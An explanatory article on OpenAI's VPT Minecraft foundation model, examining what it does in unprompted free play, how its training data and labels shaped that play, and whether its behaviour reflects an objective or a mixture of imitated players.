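# What OpenAI's VPT Minecraft model does when left to play freely, and whether its play has an objective

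## What is the VPT model, and what does free play mean here?

VPT, short for Video PreTraining, is a neural network that plays the video game Minecraft. OpenAI published it in 2022. The network takes the screen image as input and outputs keypresses and mouse movements. OpenAI trained it to predict the ones that human players used in about 70,000 hours of gameplay videos from the web. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and the first tests.

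The project's best-known result is a version that makes diamond tools, which OpenAI produced by training the network further with rewards. Before that training, the network has never been rewarded for anything, but it already plays. Anyone can start it in a new world, give it no task, and watch it chop trees, swim, hunt animals and occasionally craft a table.

### Minecraft in survival mode

Minecraft takes place in a landscape made of cubes of materials such as earth, stone, wood, sand and water. The player sees it in first person and can break most of the cubes, carry them and place them elsewhere. The game generates a new landscape for each world, so forests, seas, caves and villages are in different places each time.

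In survival mode, players start with nothing and must gather or craft everything they use. The bottom of the screen shows a row of hearts for health, a row of chicken drumsticks for hunger, and a bar with the items the player has at hand. Eating refills the drumsticks. A day and night last twenty minutes together, and zombies and other monsters appear in the dark. Players can die from monster attacks, falls or drowning. When they die, they drop everything they have and come back to life near where they started.

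The game sets no goal for this activity. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study of one of VPT's later versions, summarises survival mode as gathering resources, crafting tools and building shelters against monsters. Many people play this way, but others explore, keep animals or spend a month building a castle.

Most players begin in much the same way, whatever they want to do later, because the tools have to be made in a fixed order. Hitting a tree trunk for about three seconds yields a log. In a small crafting menu, the player turns logs into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table. Placing the table on the ground and opening it gives the player a larger menu for making tools. Planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, the wooden pickaxe breaks stone into cobblestone, and cobblestone and sticks make stone tools. The furnace, iron and finally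 diamonds come later. When Baker and colleagues timed proficient players, the median player had a crafting table after 50 seconds, wooden tools after 1.2 minutes and stone tools after 2.3 minutes, while a diamond pickaxe usually took more than 20 minutes.

This common opening makes it hard to infer a Minecraft player's objective. Someone who wants to build a castle and someone who wants diamonds both start by hitting a tree, so watching them do it reveals little about either goal. Hitting the tree long enough to get a log is unlikely to be random, though, because VPT's controls require 60 attack actions in a row, even for a player who already faces the trunk. Baker and colleagues put the odds of doing this with random button presses at one half to the sixtieth power, which is less than one in a billion billion.

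### How the network learned to play

VPT plays through almost the same interface as a person. Twenty times a second, it receives one frame of the game, which the software renders at 640 by 360 pixels and then shrinks to 128 by 128. Baker and colleagues chose that size because it was the smallest at which the menus were still legible. The network gets no map, list of nearby objects or inventory data beyond what the frame shows. For each frame, it outputs which keys and mouse buttons are pressed and how far the mouse moves. To craft an item, it therefore has to open a menu, move the cursor and drag materials into the right squares. Earlier Minecraft programs often had a ready-made command for crafting.

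The training method was behavioral cloning, which means training a model to predict the action a demonstrator took, given what the demonstrator had seen so far. For a stretch of video with *T* frames, Baker and colleagues adjusted the network's parameters, θ, to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at moment *t*, $a_t$ is the player's action at that moment, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$ is the probability the network assigns to that action given the frames up to then. The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99, about 0.69 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters little by little, over billions of frames, to reduce the total penalty.

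The penalty has no term for logs, tools, diamonds, food or staying alive. During this stage the network only predicted actions in recordings of people's games and did not control a game itself. The players' goals could influence the network only through the actions they took.

Predicting well does often require something like a guess at the players' aims, and Baker and colleagues point out that a cloned model has to infer intent from past frames alone. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a later Minecraft model, gives an example of the difficulty. A player holding an axe stands in grassland with a tree ahead. Some players in the videos go straight to the tree and chop it, while others walk past it to explore. The frames so far fit both. A network gets the lowest average penalty by dividing its probability between the two in proportion to how often players did each.

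OpenAI departed from plain copying by removing idle frames, in which the player presses nothing, from the training data. It did this because early cloned models often idled more than 95% of the time, whereas idle moments made up 35% of the human actions. The finished model's constant activity is therefore at least partly a result of this filter, and is not evidence of drive.

### Where the action labels came from

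Behavioral cloning needs both the screen and the player's actions, but web videos show only the screen. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. It trained another network, the inverse dynamics model (IDM), on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer a player's keypresses and mouse movements from video. OpenAI then used the IDM to infer the actions $a_t$ in the sum above for the 70,000 hours of web video.

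The IDM has the easier task because it can use the frames after a given moment as well as those before it. In the example of the player with the axe, if the next few frames show the view swinging left past the trunk, then the player moved the mouse left. To infer this, the IDM only has to learn how the game responds to the mouse, which is the same for every player. The cloned network has to predict the movement before it happens, and the movement depends on what the player wants.

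On recordings that the researchers had held back from training, the IDM got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Baker and colleagues found it about a hundred times more data-efficient than a behavioral cloning model trained on the same recordings, and they estimate that as little as 100 hours of recordings might have been enough. The IDM's labels still contain errors, so the foundation model learned from a slightly inaccurate record of what people pressed.

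Cloning from internet video has since spread to other games. *NitroGen* (2026), an open model for many games, was trained on actions extracted from videos that show the player's gamepad on screen.

### Four models under one name

The foundation model is VPT trained only on web videos. The largest foundation model has 0.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI also trained smaller ones with 248 million and 71 million. The other models are fine-tuned, which means that OpenAI trained a finished model further on something narrower. Cai and colleagues use short labels for three of the four main versions.

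| Model | Training after the web videos | Label in Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | None | VPT(fd) |
| Early-game model | Behavioral cloning on the first five minutes of videos that appear to start in a new world (a set of about 3,000 hours) | VPT(bc) |
| House-building model | Behavioral cloning on contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house (about 420 hours) | No label |
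| Diamond-pickaxe model | The early-game training, then reinforcement learning with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe | VPT(rl) |

In reinforcement learning, the network plays the game itself, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The diamond-pickaxe model trained this way for roughly 1.4 million ten-minute episodes. OpenAI used the 248-million-parameter network to save computing power, so a comparison with the largest foundation model reflects differences in both training and size. The label "RL" is also imprecise, because the download page, OpenAI's *Video-Pre-Training* (2022), offers two more reinforcement-learned models, one started directly from the foundation model and the other from the house-building model.

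The distinction between versions matters because reports about "VPT" often concern a fine-tuned one. OpenAI's announcement mentions diamond tools in its opening paragraph, preceded by the words "with fine-tuning". Jucys and colleagues call the diamond-pickaxe model simply "VPT" and describe its behavior as very consistent, with the model heading for the nearest tree, chopping four logs and working through the steps towards the pickaxe. A reader who thought this was the foundation model would conclude that copying human videos alone had produced a dedicated miner. The fine-tuning is easier to miss in *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023), which compares its instruction-following model with an "unconditional VPT". That baseline is an early-game model, which OpenAI had already trained towards the first minutes of a new world. Cai and colleagues distinguish the versions, and write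 only that the foundation model, VPT(fd), can freely explore the environment.

### The free-play test

Free play means running the foundation model in a new survival world with no instruction, goal input or reward. Baker and colleagues averaged their results over 2,500 episodes, each lasting 60 minutes, or 72,000 actions. An episode covers three full days and nights in the game, which is long enough for a proficient player to go well past stone tools.

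At every step the network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Jucys and colleagues report that the diamond-pickaxe model's default sampling temperature is 1, which means the software uses the probabilities unchanged. How much the randomness matters depends on the situation. When a tree is right in front of it, that model often gives the attack button a probability above 99.99%, so chance has almost no effect. With one villager to the left and another equally far to the right, the probabilities might be 40% for turning left, 40% for turning right and 20% for neither, and two runs from an identical start can then diverge within a second. A single striking video is therefore weak evidence about free play, and averages over many episodes are better evidence.

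The foundation model has no input for a goal. Baker and colleagues say their models work only from past frames and can't be asked to do a specific task. (In a separate experiment, OpenAI fine-tuned a smaller version to accept text.) If the play has a direction, it must come from the network's parameters, the world around the character and the frames so far.

Death does not end an episode. The character drops its items and reappears in the same world, at a random spot close to the original start. The software does not reset the network's memory, so frames from before the death can still affect what comes after. This effect is short-lived because the network can attend directly to only the 128 most recent frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. An hour of play can therefore include several lives, each starting with no items in a world the character may already have changed.

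During the episode, the software counts what the character collects and crafts but does not pass these counts to the network. The human play used for comparison comes from OpenAI's contractors, who used the same game engine. Early in the project, they were told only to play survival mode as they normally would, so their play from that period approximates free play, although they were paid for it.

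Counts of this kind show what the character obtained and how often, but not why. The play may serve an objective of the model's own, or it may reproduce the behaviour of the people whose actions the model learned to predict. A consistent objective would be an outcome that the model's choices favour across worlds, starting positions and moments, beyond what habit and surroundings predict. If the model had such an objective for wood, it should look for trees when it starts in a desert and go back to them after an interruption. A model that only reproduces players' behaviour might chop just as many trees in a forest, because the last few seconds on the screen resemble those in which people went on to chop. It might also take up one kind of player's aim for a while and then drift into another's.

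## What does the model do when it has no task?

With no task, the largest foundation model digs up dirt, sand and gravel, chops down trees, and occasionally turns the wood into planks, sticks or a crafting table. Baker and colleagues report that it got no further than the crafting table, so it did not make even a wooden pickaxe.

Much of the model's play is unrelated to tools. It picks flowers and crafts dyes from them, collects and eats berries and mushrooms, hunts animals, and kills zombies. It finds villages and takes rare items from their chests. It also swims, crosses uneven ground, and pillar jumps, which means repeatedly jumping and placing a block underneath itself to gain height.

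### Counts and sample videos

The evidence for these behaviours is uneven. Baker and colleagues counted items over 2,500 one-hour episodes and plot the average number per episode of logs, planks, crafting tables and materials that a player can dig by hand. Their text gives a figure only for crafting tables, 0.19 per episode. It mentions a "non-negligible amount" of sticks and gives no amounts for dyes, berries, zombies, animals or villages.

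Swimming and pillar jumping don't produce items that can be counted. The evidence for them comes from the researchers' descriptions and from clips that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI's announcement also relies on videos without counts. The clips show that the model can do these things, but they are poor evidence of how often it does them. The test produced 2,500 hours of play, so a behaviour that occurred once every hundred hours would still supply about 25 clips.

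The verbs in the list are also ambiguous. "Hunts" could mean that the model follows a cow across a field until it has killed it, or that it hits animals that happen to stand in front of it. "Finds villages" could mean that it searches for them, or that it comes across them by walking for long enough. Baker and colleagues do not report whether the model eats more when the hunger bar is low, or whether it reaches villages more often than a player walking at random would. Those comparisons, unlike the mere fact that the model sometimes eats, would be evidence about whether its play serves an end such as staying alive.

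### One crafting table in five hours

An average of 0.19 tables per hour works out at one table for every 5.3 hours of play. It also limits how many episodes can contain a table at all. If *N* is the number of tables in an episode, then

$$P(N \ge 1) \;\le\; P(N=1) + 2\,P(N=2) + 3\,P(N=3) + \dots \;=\; 0.19$$

An episode with three tables counts three times in the average, so at most 19% of the episodes contained a table. The share was that high only if no episode had more than one.

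OpenAI's contractors made 5.44 crafting tables an hour, about 29 times the model's rate. Their average may be somewhat high for ordinary play, because at one stage OpenAI asked them to start a new world every 30 minutes, and each new world calls for a new table. But even if ordinary players made tables half as often as the contractors, their rate would be about 14 times the model's.

The count may be this low because the model seldom starts making a crafting table, or because it starts and fails, for instance by dropping a plank into the wrong square of the menu. The average number of finished tables doesn't show which explanation is right.

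### A second test of the foundation model

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) provides independent measurements of VPT. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, used VPT as a comparison for their own Minecraft agent, Dreamer 4. They ran 1,000 one-hour episodes in random worlds and recorded the share in which VPT obtained each item at least once. They call the foundation model "VPT (pretrained)" and do not state its size.

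| Item | Episodes with at least one | Average time to the first one, in episodes that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 81.9% | 9.1 minutes |
| Planks | 30.6% | 25.2 minutes |
| Stick | 30.3% | 32.0 minutes |
| Crafting table | 1.7% | 41.4 minutes |
| Cobblestone | 4.8% | Not given |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0% | None obtained |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | Not given |

The steepest drop is between planks and the crafting table. The model obtained planks in 306 episodes but a table in only 17, although a player with four planks needs no new material or menu to make one. The player puts one plank in each of the four squares of the small crafting grid.

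Sticks appear almost exactly as often as planks, perhaps because the model turned nearly every supply of planks into sticks. But some of the sticks may have come from leaves, which occasionally drop one when broken. Baker and colleagues trained another network with rewards, starting from random weights, and saw it collect sticks this way without any planks.

The cobblestone is odd because mining it requires a pickaxe, which the model never had. Hafner and colleagues saw the same thing with the early-game model and attributed it to edge cases, such as exploding monsters and chests with loot. The foundation model's cobblestone probably came from similar events. Its one iron ingot in a thousand hours fits the reports of looted village chests.

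The 1.7% of episodes with a table is far below the 19% ceiling from OpenAI's test. If both results hold for the same model, episodes with any tables had about eleven on average (0.19 divided by 0.017). This is possible because VPT can hold the shift key while crafting, which makes as many copies as the materials allow. Eleven logs can then become 44 planks and the planks eleven tables. The early-game model has a similar gap, with about 0.48 tables an hour in OpenAI's test and a table in 4.7% of episodes in the later one. Differences in model size or software could also explain the gaps. If batch crafting is the explanation, nearly all episodes had no tables and a few had ten or more.

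### How human is this early game?

This behavior could be summarized as "roughly human early-game patterns". The model follows the same order of steps as human players, but the game's rules require that order of anyone who crafts a table.

The model's ability to carry out the steps is better evidence of copying, because random button presses almost never yield even a log. When Baker and colleagues used rewards to train a randomly initialized network, it never learned to collect logs reliably. The foundation model learned to chop trees early in its training, without any reward.

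A proficient person goes through the whole chain in the first minute, but the foundation model shows hardly any tendency to make planks early. If it made its first planks at a constant rate throughout the hour, and that rate produced planks in 30.6% of episodes, the average time to the first planks in those episodes would be about 28 minutes. Hafner and colleagues measured 25 minutes. An average alone can't prove that the rate is constant, but this one is hard to reconcile with a routine that the model carries out at the start of each world.

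The model gets its first log after 9 minutes on average, compared with about 22 minutes if it collected logs at a constant rate. Some episodes presumably begin beside a forest and others in a desert or on a beach. This variation would be enough to explain the early logs, but so would a real tendency to chop trees at the start of a game.

The model still has no stone tools after an hour, and the dyes, villages and pillars are not steps towards them, so the phrase is also misleading in suggesting that the model plays through the early game and then moves on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the VPT experiments, reports the researchers' guess that this is because the broad foundation model had a weaker tendency towards basic gathering and toolmaking than the early-game model. The early-game model's data shows people making tables and simple tools again and again, while in the full collection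 of videos such moments are mixed in with everything else that players do.

So "roughly human" is right about the steps and wrong about the pace. "Occasional human early-game actions" would be closer.

### Longer training and more data

OpenAI trained the largest model for 30 epochs, or passes through the 70,000 hours of video. The amounts that the model gathered and crafted in free play stopped rising around the tenth epoch, but its predictions of web players' actions kept improving after that.

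Part of the explanation may be that the later passes taught the network about situations that free play seldom reaches. The videos include people smelting iron in furnaces, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the model may have some latent ability to do this once it has the prerequisites. In free play it never makes a furnace, so the ability would not show. Versions that OpenAI fine-tuned from later stages of the training crafted more, so the later passes did have an effect, and free play is an incomplete test of what the network has learned.

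More data had a clearer effect. Baker and colleagues trained models on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of play, and those trained on more play collected more logs, mined more and crafted more. Only models trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables, which is unsurprising because making one takes several skills in sequence.

The models in the series differ in more than the amount of training data, though. Those with up to 1,000 hours learned from contractors' recordings, which contain the exact keypresses, while those with 5,000 hours or more learned from web videos, for which the keypresses were inferred. All of them had 71 million parameters except the model trained on the full 70,000 hours, which had 0.5 billion. This jump in size probably made the extra data look less helpful than it was, because the larger network plays worse in free play.

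### Why the smallest network does best

Of OpenAI's three foundation models, the smallest, with 71 million parameters, performed best overall in free play. It made some wooden tools, which the largest never did. The middle one also seemed better at crafting than the largest. The comparison is imperfect because the two smaller models made 15 passes through the data instead of 30, and OpenAI trained each model only once. The extra passes probably don't explain the largest model's weaker results, because its item counts did not fall during training.

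The networks' ranking at predicting the players in the web videos is the reverse of their ranking at crafting. The largest network predicts those players best but crafts the least when it plays.

Baker and colleagues suspect that the game looks different in free play than in the web videos. Free play runs on the same game engine that the contractors used, while players on the web choose their own graphics settings, a point made in the conference version of the paper. The larger networks may have fitted the look of those videos so closely that they do worse when the game looks slightly different.

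Their evidence comes from contractors' recordings, which look like the test game. On recordings none of the networks had trained on, the smallest network predicted the players' actions best, just as it did best in free play. OpenAI then fine-tuned all three networks on the house-building recordings, which come from the same engine. After just a few training steps, all three predicted a separate set of contractor recordings much better, and the largest was now ahead. By the end of fine-tuning, it was also the best at crafting. A few steps seem too little to teach a network much about Minecraft, but they could be enough for it to adjust to a new look.

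They could also be enough for the model to adjust to the way contractors play. OpenAI's contractors made both sets of recordings, so the two sets may share habits of play as well as graphics. Baker and colleagues mention a different style of play as a possible reason why the foundation model predicts contractors' actions poorly, but they call their investigation inconclusive. A cleaner test would leave the network unchanged and vary only the game's graphics settings, but they do not report one.

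If the hypothesis is right, the largest network's low figure of 0.19 tables partly reflects how well it recognises what is on the screen. A network that has trouble making out a trunk or a menu square will craft little, whatever it learned about players' aims. In that case, the figure is weak evidence that the model is indifferent to tables, and the smallest network would better show what cloning produces in this version of the game.

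### What the published tests leave out

Baker and colleagues published averages and sample clips. They did not publish full recordings of the episodes, the variation between episodes, or how much of the hour the model spent walking, swimming, digging and working in menus. The shaded band around their averages is the standard error, which shows how precisely the average is estimated. With 2,500 episodes, it is only a fiftieth of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much single episodes vary.

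The percentages from Hafner and colleagues fill a small part of this gap by showing that the model collected no logs in about one episode in five. They don't show whether, in the other episodes, it spent the hour among trees or hit one trunk in passing. They also don't show what it did after an interruption, such as a zombie attack while it was chopping.

Other work with VPT adds little about free play. CraftJarvis' *Built-in Models*, a documentation page for a Minecraft research toolkit, includes a short program that loads a released foundation model and lets it play for 1,200 steps, or one minute, but the page reports no results. *MCU* (2023), a benchmark for Minecraft agents, runs VPT without instructions, but it uses the early-game and diamond-pickaxe models rather than the foundation model.

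Anyone with a suitable computer can produce the missing recordings, because OpenAI released the game environment and the foundation model's weights in three sizes. However, OpenAI warns on its download page that newer versions of PyTorch, the software library that runs the network, might subtly change the model's behaviour and keep it from reaching the reported performance. Anyone running a new test would first have to check whether the model still makes 0.19 crafting tables an hour.

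## Whose play was the model trained to predict?

OpenAI describes the training material as videos of "human Minecraft play". The videos show only players who recorded their games and posted the recordings online, often as a guide for beginners or the start of a new series. OpenAI's filters and automatic labels then changed the record of their play that the network was trained on.

### Search terms for beginners

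OpenAI found the videos through keyword searches, and Baker and colleagues list 29 search terms. Sixteen are for guides and beginners' material, such as "minecraft survival for dummies". Nine are for first episodes or new worlds, a few of them in Turkish and other languages. Only four, such as "minecraft survival longplay", are for survival play in general.

People who make such videos have an audience. The maker of a beginners' guide is usually an experienced player demonstrating simple steps, and the host of a series has a reason to keep something happening on screen. Casual players who don't record themselves are missing from the data. The network could therefore pick up habits that serve viewers, such as opening a chest just to show what is in it.

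Despite the emphasis on beginnings, the player probably already has tools and a crafting table in most of the footage. In a half-hour first episode, the player spends only the first few minutes on the first tools. The early-game set makes up only about 4% of the 70,000 hours, though OpenAI selected it by keywords in titles and descriptions, which will have missed some new worlds.

### What the filters removed

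OpenAI preferred videos that resembled its test game, which was single-player Minecraft 1.16 on a computer with the default look. The researchers rejected any video whose title or description contained any of 15 keywords. Keywords such as "ps4" and "pocket edition" removed play on consoles and phones. Others removed multiplayer games, time-lapses, animations, installation guides and skyblock, a popular Minecraft variant. About 270,000 hours of video remained.

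An image classifier then reduced this to about 70,000 hours. To train it, OpenAI paid five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to sort 8,800 video frames into three groups: survival mode without overlays, survival mode with overlays such as a channel logo or the player's face, and everything else. The workers recognised survival mode by the hearts and drumsticks at the bottom of the screen, which are missing in creative mode. The classifier checked three frames per second of video. OpenAI selected videos in which at least 80% of the frames showed survival mode without overlays, and kept only the stretches of such frames that lasted at least five seconds.

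This removed people who build in creative mode. It also removed some of the performers that the search terms favour, because a video that shows the player's face in the corner throughout fails the 80% test.

Cleaning the footage had a large effect on play. Baker and colleagues trained two small networks with the same computing power on the opening minutes of early-game videos, one on 14,785 uncleaned hours and the other on 2,094 clean hours. The network trained on clean footage made about ten times as many crafting tables.

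Keeping only clean stretches of video also means that many clips start in the middle of an activity. If a subscribe button appears while a player is chopping a tree, one clip ends there and the next may begin with the player walking away with the wood. The shortest clips have 100 frames, fewer than the 128 in the model's context window. The foundation model also received no titles or sound (OpenAI used the players' speech only in a separate experiment), so only the picture could show whether a player was walking to a village or a mine. Baker and colleagues do not report the typical clip length, so the share of training that lacked earlier context is unknown.

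### Errors in the action labels

On contractor recordings, the IDM got 90.6% of keypresses right and had an R² of 0.97 for mouse movement. R² has this standard definition:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (m_t - \hat m_t)^2}{\sum_t (m_t - \bar m)^2}$$

Here $m_t$ is the actual movement at moment *t*, $\hat m_t$ is the IDM's estimate and $\bar m$ is the average movement. A value of 0.97 means the IDM's squared errors add up to 3% of what they would be if it always guessed the average.

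The IDM's accuracy on web videos is unknown, because nobody recorded the keypresses behind them. As a precaution, OpenAI randomly varied the colours, brightness and angle of the IDM's training images, which should make the IDM less sensitive to differences in how videos look. It also labelled web videos in overlapping stretches of 128 frames. Except at the ends of a video, it used only the middle 64 labels of each stretch, for which the IDM had plenty of frames on both sides.

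An average over all keypresses can also hide errors on rare keys. *Pixels to Keys* (2026), a study of the same labelling problem in Trackmania and Cyberpunk 2077, lists very uneven action frequencies as one of the difficulties. In Minecraft, players hold the forward key for long stretches but open the inventory only now and then. An IDM that never detected the inventory key would still be right about that key in nearly every frame, but a network trained on its labels would never learn to open the inventory, which contains the small crafting menu.

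How do such errors affect the copy? When the IDM is unsure about a frame, OpenAI's method draws the label at random according to the IDM's probabilities. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, work out what a network learns from labels like these if it has unlimited video and learns perfectly. In their simplified setting, the IDM sees only the current state *s* and the next state *s′*:

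$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \int \hat h(a \mid s, s')\, v^*(s' \mid s)\, ds'$$

The copy's probability for an action *a*, written $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$, is the IDM's probability for that action, $\hat h$, averaged over everything that players' games led to next. The term $v^*$ gives how often each next state followed. Morin and colleagues also prove a limit on the copy's error:

$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\, D_{KL}(h^* \,\|\, \hat h)$$

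$D_{KL}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, $\pi^*$ is the players' real behaviour, and $h^*$ is a perfect IDM. So on average, the copy is no further from the players' real behaviour than the IDM is from a perfect IDM.

The copy can be more accurate than its labels, because errors can cancel out. Suppose half the players at some spot turn left and half turn right, and the IDM labels each left turn as a right turn and each right turn as a left. Every label is wrong, but the copy still turns left half the time. One-sided errors do not cancel out, so if the IDM misses a third of all inventory presses, the copy will open its inventory a third less often than the players did. The proof also covers only situations that the players reached, and in free play the model can reach situations that few players did.

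Long actions are especially sensitive to small errors. Collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row, so a model that imitated this but released the button at random in 1% of frames would finish only about 55% (0.99⁶⁰) of its attempts without interruption. The foundation model collects logs in most hour-long episodes, which suggests that such errors are rare in footage of tree chopping.

*Watch and Learn* (2025), a paper about using online videos to train agents to operate computers, reports that training on noisy labels can make an agent worse than not using them. Its IDM labelled 91.7% of actions correctly, compared with 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, and the better labels produced better agents. For Minecraft, Baker and colleagues trained several IDMs on different amounts of contractor play, used each one to label the early-game videos, and trained a new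 network on each set of labels. The networks crafted nothing unless the IDM had been trained on at least 10 hours of recordings, and they made crafting tables only when it had been trained on at least 50. Training the IDM on more than 100 hours brought little or no further gain.

OpenAI labelled the foundation model's training videos with an IDM trained on 1,962 hours of contractor recordings, far past that point. The foundation model is therefore unlikely to make few crafting tables because of label errors that more recordings would have fixed. This comparison would not reveal errors that all the IDMs shared, for instance because web videos look different from contractor recordings.

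### The missing pauses

Baker and colleagues note that people pause, for example to wait for something in the game or to get a glass of water. The early models copied people badly, often idling more than 95% of the time, compared with 35% for people.

Part of the cause was probably the way those models chose their keys. At first, OpenAI's networks decided on each key independently. In an example from Baker and colleagues, half the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. A network that treats the keys independently can only give each of the four actions a probability of 50%, so it does none of them about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), although no player paused. OpenAI later made the network choose among whole combinations of keys. When the researchers compared the two designs, the one with independent keys idled far more, even though its training data contained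 no idle frames.

The model's idling may have led to more idling. While a player does nothing, one frame often looks much like the next, and the reason the pause ends, such as the player coming back from the kitchen, is not on the screen. If the model slightly underestimates the chance of a pause ending, it will produce more still frames, which make further idling more likely.

OpenAI tried removing every idle frame, only runs of three or more idle frames, and only runs of 21 or more. Filtering generally increased crafting, and removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the other options. The researchers had already trained their largest models with every idle frame removed when they found this out.

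The foundation model thus learned to predict players who never stop. If a player stands still in a shelter until morning, the whole night passes between two frames of the training data, whereas a night spent digging adds thousands of frames. The model had no examples of waiting, even though waiting is sometimes sensible in Minecraft.

The filter also affects the comparison with contractors. If people idle in 35% of frames, an hour of uninterrupted play contains as many actions as 92 minutes of ordinary play. Contractors made about 29 times as many crafting tables per hour as the model. If they paused as often as people in general, they made about 44 times as many per action.

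### Why contractors became harder to predict

During training, the network's loss, meaning its average penalty for wrong predictions, kept falling on web videos, including those OpenAI had held back from training. On the contractors' recordings, the loss began to rise after seven of the 30 passes through the data. If the network had just memorised its training videos, its loss on the held-back web videos should have risen too. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may play differently from the people in the web videos, or that their game may look different.

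OpenAI's instructions to the contractors support the idea that they played differently from web players. *Contractor Demonstrations*, a copy of OpenAI's notes on the recordings, includes a request that at least half of the uploads come from the first 30 minutes of a game. In another message, OpenAI asks for sessions of mostly tree chopping and admits that this gets boring quickly. The recordings in the loss test included such sessions. OpenAI also started with only ten contractors, picked at random from the applicants. As the network learned more exactly what web players do, it may have come to predict less chopping than the contractors actually did.

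The contractors' recordings were also darker than many web videos. The contractors could not change their graphics settings, and their recorder used the game's default brightness of 0. OpenAI set the brightness to 2 in its free-play tests because that value is very common in online videos, so the contractors' recordings did not perfectly match the test game either.

The two losses may also measure different things. OpenAI compared the network's predictions with the IDM's labels on web videos, but with real keypresses on contractor recordings. If the network learned to predict the IDM's mistakes during the later passes, its web loss would fall while its contractor loss could rise, even if the contractors and the people in the web videos played the same way with the same settings.

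This loss dropped quickly after a little fine-tuning on house building. Building a house and chopping trees for a whole session are different kinds of play, so the drop suggests that the difference was in how the recordings look. But the two sets of recordings share the contractors' habits and real keypresses as well as the graphics, and these could also explain the drop.

The contractor data might let researchers test the effect of how the game looks on its own. It includes the players' actions and a saved game from the start of each segment, so a researcher could try to replay the same actions at a different brightness and measure the loss again.

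The rising loss does not show that free play became less human. The model's item counts did not fall during those passes. *Pixels to Play* (2025), a paper about a later model that plays many games, also warns that measurements on recordings may not match performance in the game.

### The players behind the copy

The foundation model was trained to predict the play of people who post videos of survival mode on a computer, with pauses and stretches with overlays removed. The contractors are a different group, and the model was never directly trained to predict their play. Comparing the crafting tables it makes with theirs therefore compares it with people it did not learn to imitate.

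Counting the tables the web players made would be fairer, but outsiders cannot do this. When the user roger-creus (2024) asked for the labelled videos on the project's code page, a collaborator replied that OpenAI had not released the original training set in any form. Another collaborator suggested MineDojo's public index of Minecraft videos, which could provide a similar but not identical sample.

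Even without a count, the make-up of the data could explain several features of free play. Flowers, village chests and pillar jumping are ordinary parts of a survival series. The lack of a fixed opening routine would make sense if most players in the footage are already past the opening. The data might also explain why the model makes planks in many more episodes than it makes tables. A player halfway through a series often turns logs into planks for a wall or a staircase and already has a table at home. A network that copies this player would make planks without then making a table, even in a new world where it doesn't have one.

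The data alone cannot explain why the three foundation models play differently, because all of them learned from the same web videos.

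## What should a copy of many players with different aims do?

The players in the training videos had different aims, which the training data does not label. Probability theory still determines how a network that predicted these players perfectly would act in free play. The foundation model does not predict them perfectly, but this ideal is a standard for judging its play.

### The mixture of players

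Let *g* stand for a player's aim, such as gathering wood or exploring. For a perfect copy, the probability of an action $a_t$ after the frames $o_1, \dots, o_t$ is

$$P(a_t \mid o_{1:t}) = \sum_g P(g \mid o_{1:t})\; P(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, g)$$

The first factor is the share of players with aim *g* among players whose games could have produced these frames. The second is how often players with that aim take the action at this point. Behavioral cloning pushes the network towards this sum because these probabilities give the lowest average penalty.

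The network can produce the right probabilities without a list of aims. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) write the same kind of sum for language models, in which the hidden variable can be a writer's intention or emotional state. They note that nobody calculates the right-hand side in practice. Training fits the left-hand side directly, and the aims may never appear in the network in a recognisable form.

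### Gatherers and explorers

Suppose the videos contain only two kinds of player, in equal numbers. When a tree is in front of them, gatherers attack it with probability 0.9 and explorers with probability 0.2. At the first tree, the ideal copy attacks with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

If the model attacks, the next frames show a swinging hand and a cracking trunk. More gatherers than explorers produce such frames, so by Bayes' rule, the gatherers' share rises to 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. The probability that the model attacks at the next choice is then 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2, or 0.77.

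| Attacks so far | Share of gatherers | Probability of attacking next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

After three attacks, the copy behaves almost exactly like a gatherer. If it passes the first tree instead, the gatherers' share falls to 0.11 and the probability of attacking the next tree to 0.28. Over many runs, about half settle into gathering and half into exploring, as if the software had picked one player at the start of each run and copied only that player. The software only samples actions, and the first few samples shift the later probabilities toward gathering or exploring, so the split arises without any step that selects an aim.

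A "choice" in this example must be a decision lasting a second or more. VPT samples 20 actions a second, and a player pressing the attack button in one frame will nearly always press it in the next, so single frames are not separate evidence.

### Averaging, redrawing and keeping an aim

VPT can copy players who move differently without averaging their movements. It divides mouse movement along each axis into 11 steps and gives a probability to each combination. If half the players turn 30 degrees left to get around a tree and half turn 30 degrees right, VPT can assign 50% to each turn and nothing to walking into the trunk. A network that outputs a single movement, and is trained to minimise the squared distance to what the demonstrators did, would learn the average turn, which is zero, and hit the tree. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions*, describe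 this problem as the reason robotics researchers looked for other training penalties.

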